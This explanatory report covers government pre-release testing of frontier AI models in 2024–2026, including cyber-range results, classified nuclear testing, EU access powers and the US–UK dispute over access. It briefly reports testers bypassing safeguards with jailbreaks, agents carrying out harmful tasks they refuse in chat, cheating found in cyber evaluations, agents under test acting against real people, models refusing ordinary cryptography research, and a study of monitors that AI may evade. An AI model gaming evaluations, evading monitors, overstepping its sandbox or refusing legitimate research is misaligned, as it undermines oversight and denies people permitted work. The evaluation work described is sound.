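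Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

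| Case | Who heard first | What the public has | When the rest comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | The maintainer | Full details after a fix or a deadline | Often within about 90 days |
| Flaws found by Mythos Preview | The maintainers | Details of some fixed flaws, hashes for many others | After each fix |
| Anthropic's lattice papers | Several cryptographers | The papers and an independent assessment | Already public |
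| Weaknesses announced on 5 December | The US government | The fact that they exist, and advice to switch | No date given |

There are good reasons to treat the last case differently. Nobody can patch a mathematical weakness, so every affected system has to switch methods. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would expire long before most organisations were ready.

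Publishing the method could also expose old secrets years after everyone had switched to new encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Updating a program protects it from then on, but changing encryption doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied.

On the other hand, withholding a method works only until somebody else finds it. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Pimpale (2026) had already warned publicly in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might break the mathematics behind public-key encryption. The December announcements confirmed that possibility, which gives other researchers a much better reason to look for a method.

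Experts also began to guess the missing names at once. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's notice that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, which the notice did not mention. He thought that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed, but that RSA, another widely used method, might be safe enough for now. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised assuming more broadly that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

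Neither company has confirmed these guesses, but if Valsorda is right, leaving out the names did little to hide them from a skilled attacker and mainly kept them from less expert defenders. This hardly matters to an organisation that can switch quickly, because the advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. An organisation that needs years to switch, though, would like to know which systems to change first and whether another existing method would do in the meantime.

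Silence about how severe the weaknesses are has done clearer harm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government has explained whether the discoveries break any algorithm completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Without that explanation, people online claimed that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies could probably have described the severity in general terms on 2 December without revealing a method. They did not say that there was no immediate threat until three days later, and no independent group has published an assessment, although one did for the lattice papers. British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists and that the threat is not immediate, but the public cannot check their evidence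 either.

Secrecy about one discovery may also lead to restrictions on the kind of research that produced it. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA had asked the companies to pause such work and confine it to small teams cooperating with the agency. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, adds that models were refusing to help colleagues with ordinary research they would have assisted a few weeks earlier.

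Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. Goldwasser (2026) makes a related argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their own statement to argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This objection is hard to dismiss now because governments and companies are hurrying to adopt the post-quantum standards, and as many capable people as possible should look for weaknesses in them before everyone depends on them.

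## How does a government get to test a model before release?

In the United States and Britain, a government can test an unreleased model if the developer agrees. The EU has had the power to demand access to models since August 2026, but the law sets conditions and may not cover a model that is still in development. Most testing before release therefore depends on voluntary agreements between companies and government institutes, and the public knows about these agreements mainly from press releases.

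### From agreement to report

The government and the company usually begin by signing a memorandum of understanding, which records what they intend to do. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the first American memorandums as not legally binding. If a company stopped sharing its models, the government could not enforce the agreement in court.

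The developer then gives the testers a way to use the model, such as an application programming interface (API), which lets their software exchange messages with it. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used an API to test OpenAI's o1. Their software sent o1 a task and a list of tools, then ran each command o1 replied with on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result, until o1 finished the task or ran out of steps. With an API, the developer doesn't have to share the model's weights, but it may be able to see the testers' questions, which is a problem if the questions are secret.

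Testers also need to know which version of the model they have. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the American testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. The version may also be unfinished. The early o1 lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their software to work around these faults, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher.

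Some tests need secret information, so the American agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's job is to lead the unclassified evaluations and coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

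The time allowed is often short. The institutes had only a "limited period" with o1, and the British team said it could not tell how capable the model was at its best. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with a covered frontier model, one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, before trusted partners receive it. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company could offer less.

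Before release, the testers tell the developer what they found. NIST describes any resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements", which means the company decides whether to make them.

The least clear part of the process is who decides what the public can read. In 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports, but the British institute held back its biology findings. By November 2026, the American centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

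The texts of the American agreements do not appear to be public. According to the announcements, the government gets access before and after release, gives feedback, and can test in classified settings. But the announcements don't specify which models a company has to offer, how many days the testers get, or whether the company can block a report. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

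### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the agreements covered "major new models" from each company. The institute would also work with the companies on measuring dangerous abilities and reducing the risks, and it planned to consult its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements.

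These agreements built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the companies' voluntary commitments of the same year, so it was unclear whether they would survive the change of president in January 2025. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it kept testing models, although observers had expected it to concentrate on speeding up AI development.

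On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs", but CAISI did not explain in the announcement which terms had changed.

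The stated purpose changed. In 2024, the institute wanted to evaluate "capabilities and safety risks" and find ways to reduce the risks. The 2026 announcement is about national security and says the agreements also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A government that wants to know how far ahead its companies are has a reason to test their models even if it isn't worried about safety. It also has less reason to publish the results, because foreign rivals would want the same information.

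CAISI reported in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This shows that companies did give the government early access to some models. But the total also includes tests of models already on sale, so it doesn't show how many models the government tested before release.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The most detailed public example of this kind of testing is the joint work of the American and British institutes in 2024. They first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, and NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November.

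The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared the model with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tester | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
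| Hacking challenges at apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% is the best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. On the public hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that the smaller gaps might be within the margin of error.

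The biology results show how much elicitation matters. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, Sonnet did about as well as the other models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it software for analysing biological data, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. A tester who skipped this step could have concluded the model was well below expert level.

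In most cases, the American team got past the safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering forbidden requests) that anyone could find online. The British team used both public and private jailbreaks and could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that a company may have further protections against misuse.

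The institutes then tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December, for the same three kinds of ability but not for the strength of its safeguards. The American team gave it ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. The margin of error was about eight percentage points either way, so the result suggests a modest improvement but doesn't establish its precise size. Experts from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were.

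The British team used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had kept private. On those that a technically skilled novice should be able to solve, o1 scored 79% and the best comparison model scored 90%. At the next level, for people with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, the report's summary gives o1 a score of 46%, the same as the best comparison model, but the results section gives 36%. That level had only 13 tasks, so one more success would have added nearly eight points.

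A more important limitation was that most of the British challenges needed only novice or apprentice skills. Just two needed expert skills, and none were as hard as the work of a government hacking team. The challenges suited the models of 2024, which failed most of the harder tasks, but they could not have measured a model like Claude Mythos Preview. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human professional would have cost, so a user with a larger budget might have got better results from o1.

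The o1 report is more informative than many company reports. It includes example tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, the margins of error and a list of what the testers did not cover. Reed and colleagues later found several such details missing from companies' own reports.

The institutes did not judge whether either model was safe to release. In the o1 report, they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". Unlike a drug regulator, which decides whether a company can sell a drug, the institutes only measured some of a model's abilities and left the decision to the company. This made the arrangement easier for companies to accept, but also meant that a worrying score would not by itself have delayed a release.

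### When the government owns the secrets

A company can hire biologists and hackers to test its models, but it can't easily hire someone to explain how to build a nuclear weapon, because much of that knowledge is classified. Without it, the company may not recognise a dangerous answer.

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal information that could help someone develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The company did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific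 laboratories.

The secrecy also made problems hard to fix, because the NNSA could not give Anthropic a list of dangerous facts and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic described their solution in August 2025. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see.

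Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. The company generated hundreds of artificial conversations to test it without using real ones, and the NNSA checked that the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying examples and raised no false alarms.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because worrying conversations are much rarer in real use than in the test. Overall, 96.2% of the labels were correct, which implies that about three-quarters of the test examples were worrying. Nearly all real conversations are innocent, so even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than real cases. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. The company corrected these mistakes by having a second system review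 groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running.

The public cannot check how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons before or after this work. But the tests led to a safeguard, and the public has learned how well it performed and some of the mistakes it made. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. In other classified areas, governments could likewise keep the findings secret and let the company describe the protection it built.

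### The international network

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US belong to a network of AI testing bodies established in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

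Members of the network use its joint exercises mainly to learn how to test models. The exercises don't give smaller countries access to a company's next model. For the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a study of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. South Korea and five other members contributed (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

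The network's third exercise looked at AI agents, and every member except the US took part. The network published the results in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains that the members focused on methodological problems and did not name the models.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Japan and South Korea translated tasks and checked the results in their own languages. In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40% of cases, while the best results in an earlier exercise that tested conversation instead of action were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and topics were different, but it suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when it has tools.

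The members also compared human and AI graders. The two AI graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than people in most languages. This matters because government testers have relied on AI graders too, including in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests, where another model usually marked the answers to questions. Marking an answer against a known solution is easier than judging whether a long series of actions was safe, so a method that works for the first task can fail at the second.

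In the cybersecurity part, which the UK led, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same public hacking challenges on two open models, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. But when AISI tested Mythos Preview less than a year later, on a much longer task, the model kept improving up to 100 million tokens. A limit that is high enough for one generation of models can be too low to show what the next can do. In the joint tests, the testers also found faults in the virtual computers in between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the test setup may have caused some of the failures.

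The network's members completed their first guidance on good practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It covers how outside testers should choose tests, draw out a model's abilities and keep records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises essays by individual members. Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding jailbreaks and sensitive data about weapons or hacking. France's institute recommends that testers with limited resources first ask what decision a test will inform, and what result would change it.

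### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and China

Some members have also made their own agreements with companies. Singapore signed one with Microsoft in June 2026 on testing advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October, it signed one with Anthropic, which promised "technical exchanges" with the government to evaluate the company's models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). That agreement also covers responding to incidents (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). A technical exchange could include early access to a model, or it could mean only discussing methods and results.

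The joint exercises are the clearest public evidence of what Japanese and South Korean testers do. They show that both countries can help with tests in their own languages, which American and British testers might do badly, but they don't show whether either country gets models before release.

China is not a member of the network. Zhipu promised in Seoul to share information with its home government, but it is not clear from that promise whether Chinese officials test its models or what they look for.

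Other governments can still test many Chinese models, because the developers publish the weights and anyone can download them. CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after the company released it in June 2026. A government doesn't need the developer's agreement to test these models, and it can remove the safeguards itself. But by then the model is available to everyone else too, and the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded if the government finds something dangerous.

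### The EU's power to demand access

The European Commission can compel a company to give it access to a model. Article 92 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is obeying the law. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. A company that does not provide access by the deadline risks a fine.

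The EU AI Office is likely to start by requesting documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the system, because the office needs to know what a model can do before it can judge whether the company has met its duties. The office can also talk to the company about its tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model.

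If the European Commission requests a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows it to seek the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, along with any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This keeps the testers' questions secret from the company, which is hard to do when they use its API.

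The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it checks their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This protects against conflicts of interest, but it could count against some of the most experienced testers, who learned to test advanced models by working with the companies that build them.

The Commission can also order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the law.

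The Commission's power to insist on testing a model months before release is less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission can keep a model off the market, which suggests that it can sometimes act before a launch, but it would need to know about the danger in time. Under the code of practice, the full model report is due on release day at the earliest, so the AI Office may receive its best evidence just as the public starts using the model.

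A voluntary agreement can give testers earlier access, help from the company's engineers, and a version of the model without safeguards. The engineers' help is valuable when a model is unfinished, as o1 was. The EU's rules forbid companies from imposing technical limits that seriously hinder a test, but a company that wants the test to succeed can also help the testers.

The EU's advantage is that a company can't simply refuse. Under a voluntary agreement, the company can withdraw, and another government can interfere. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI their models before release, then reversed the request, according to a *Telegraph* report that The Straits Times described in October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

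## What has the UK institute found, and can it keep its access?

AISI has found that the best models' hacking ability grew very quickly in 2026. In April, a model took over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By November, another model could break into a much better protected network on every attempt. AISI still had early access to new American models that month, but it had missed several in September, reportedly because the White House asked the companies to hold them back.

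### The April tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, Mythos Preview had an average success rate of 73% over five runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

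The second test used AISI's two cyber ranges, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step takeover of a corporate network, in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts with the same budget.

Mythos Preview could not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck on the parts that involve ordinary office computing, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

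AISI's most important caveat was that the ranges had no active defenders. In a real company, someone might notice the attack partway through and disconnect the machine. The ranges also lacked common security tools. AISI had told the model to attack and given it network access, so the test doesn't show whether the model would attack unprompted or could gain that access on its own.

These conditions made the task easier than a real attack, but the token limit made it harder, because a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs, which would also help protect them against human hackers.

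### Why the number of attempts matters

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good at The Last Ones. A model that succeeds 45% of the time could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in the next.

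The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a success rate, shows how uncertain these results are. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of n attempts, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it gives about 31% to 83%. Any success rate between 31% and 60% is therefore compatible with both results.

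The overlap means that these results alone are weak evidence of a difference between the two versions, but it doesn't prove that the versions were equally good. If they were equally good and chance alone divided the nine successes, one would beat the other by at least three about 37% of the time. With 50 attempts each, the same success rates would give intervals of about 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, which do not overlap.

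The Cooling Tower result is some evidence that the newer version was better, because the earlier one had never finished that range. But ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a success rate as high as 28%, so a model that fails every time may just need more attempts. The April result did not prove that Mythos Preview could not complete an industrial attack, and the newer version completed one within weeks.

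A small number of attempts matters less if the question is whether a model can do something at all, because one success is enough to show that it can. An attacker may also be able to keep trying. At a success rate of 30%, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about two-thirds. But on a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

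AISI also concluded from the May results that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. This complicates pre-deployment testing, because the version testers see may be weaker than the one the company eventually sells.

### How quickly the tests become too easy

In the same May post, AISI estimated how fast models' hacking ability was growing. It used a large set of separate hacking tasks and assigned each one the time a human expert would need. It then used each model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

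In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks almost three times as long and the second almost six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

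AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the results for the best models depend on very few tasks. The doubling time is more robust. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate results on software tasks imply about 4.2 months.

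By May, however, the tasks had become too easy. AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Since the longest would take an expert 12 hours, AISI could not tell how the model would do on a task that takes a week.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design. In the earlier ranges, AISI had planted a way in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range had stronger security controls and no planted route, so a model had to find weaknesses that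 the designers had not intended.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unless Sol had very few attempts, the gap is too large to be luck.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
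|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model use to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

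AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. The models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." When two models pass every time, the test can't show which is more capable or how much the next model improves on them, so AISI will need a harder range again.

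### What AISI publishes and what it keeps private

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes far more than evaluations of single models. Its broadest publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report combines results from two years of studying more than 30 advanced AI systems, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, to show how abilities have changed. For example, AISI found that models were already well ahead of experts on its biology questions and were quickly catching up in chemistry, where the experts scored 48%. It also tested whether models could write laboratory protocols and work out why an experiment had failed, and saw considerable progress on both.

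Some of the UK AI Security Institute's studies help governments judge how long restricting a dangerous model will be useful. In one, the institute compared leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held, keeping a model like Mythos Preview from the public would give defenders roughly half a year before an open model could do the same things.

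AISI's blog also lists free tools for other testers. Inspect, released in 2024, is software for running evaluations. A newer tool, optstop, sets how many times to repeat a test, continuing while the result is uncertain and stopping when more attempts would add little. This helps with the problem of drawing conclusions from ten runs. Other posts report problems with the tests themselves. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score does not always show skill.

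AISI is more open about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. In April and May, it published separate posts on the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with scores and, for Mythos Preview, the number of attempts. Its blog has no comparable posts on whether either model could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI does publish biology research, including two October 2026 studies of AI tools for biologists, and the Trends Report gives overall results. But AISI usually publishes little that readers could use to check a company's verdict on a new model's biological risks.

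The difference makes sense. A cyber range is fictional, so AISI can describe its steps without naming a flaw in anyone's real network. A realistic biology task involves a real pathogen, so its details could help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold the tasks, but a weaker reason to withhold a short verdict on each model, because companies already publish their own verdicts.

AISI sometimes conceals which company made a model. In December 2026, it published a report on how well other software can monitor AI models. The most recent model in that report is code-named DERWENT, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that AISI did not disclose whose model it is. A developer may be more willing to share an unfinished model anonymously. But the public can't find out whether the company fixed the problems AISI found, or whether DERWENT is already on sale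 under another name.

### The models AISI did not get in September

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only US organisations could use the model at first. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners "as quickly as possible".

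The British government did not complain in public. The Cabinet Office said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI also still had access to OpenAI's models, and tested GPT-6 Astra the same week OpenAI released it.

A wider dispute became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment.

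Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. By the time the dispute became public, customers could therefore already use models that the British government had reportedly been unable to test before release.

A senior Trump administration official gave security as the reason, telling Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models at the time.

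This argument has some force when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Each extra organisation with access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak, and American agencies would want to fix their own systems first. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations in July. It resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So even with access to Mythos 5.1, AISI could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on it in September.

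As another reason, the official told Politico that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, unless the US had already finished its own review of that model. The policy may also have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

The US can test a model first without excluding Britain. If American testers finish two weeks before a release, AISI still has two weeks. But if the company releases the model as soon as the American review ends, AISI gets no time before release. It can then test the public version, as anyone can, but it may not get a version without safeguards, and it can no longer warn the developer before release.

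The British side made its case in private, but AISI's work shows why Britain would want early access. AISI measures how quickly models' hacking abilities are growing to help governments prepare, and the NCSC uses such findings to advise businesses. After the Zero Energy results, for example, the NCSC told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. Such advice is more useful if it comes before attackers can get the model.

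The gap also affected what the public could learn about biological risks. Anthropic relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1 to conclude that Opus 5.5 fell short of the company's upper threshold for biological weapons. AISI had apparently tested neither model before release, so it could not have given its own view of either one in time.

### What access has AISI had since?

In October, the White House reportedly allowed AISI to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the *Telegraph* report of 11 October. The change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to *The Straits Times*, so the public doesn't know why the Trump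 administration changed its mind or whether it attached any conditions.

AISI's later publications are better evidence that access resumed. AISI included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in its December report on monitoring. Anthropic released that model on 9 November, and 凤凰网 reports that AISI tested it with safeguards switched off. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, also without cyber safeguards. Both companies were therefore giving AISI more than early access to the public product.

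| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes, without safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | Yes, without cyber safeguards |

There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, but it expects to test other companies' models in future. DERWENT could belong to any developer.

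Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra was also a short time for such a difficult test. Half of the 12 attempts took at least 15.4 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in time. If the next range takes a model a week to solve, four days will be too short for a single attempt, even if no government blocks AISI's access.

Whether AISI can keep its access depends mostly on decisions made in the US. The most capable models come from American companies, and Britain has no equivalent of the EU's power to demand access to a model. The White House interrupted the arrangement in September with only a request, and the US government has stronger tools, such as the export controls it used on Anthropic's models earlier that year.

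The companies have reasons to keep giving AISI access. AISI can test for dangers that the companies may miss, and they have signed several agreements with it. Google DeepMind expanded its research partnership with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on evaluating high-risk capabilities. But such an agreement does little to preserve access if the company's own government objects.

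Narayan also planned new legal requirements in October. According to Butcher, these amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about past attacks, but AISI would not gain a right to test future models.

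## Why did the US government stop publishing its evaluations?

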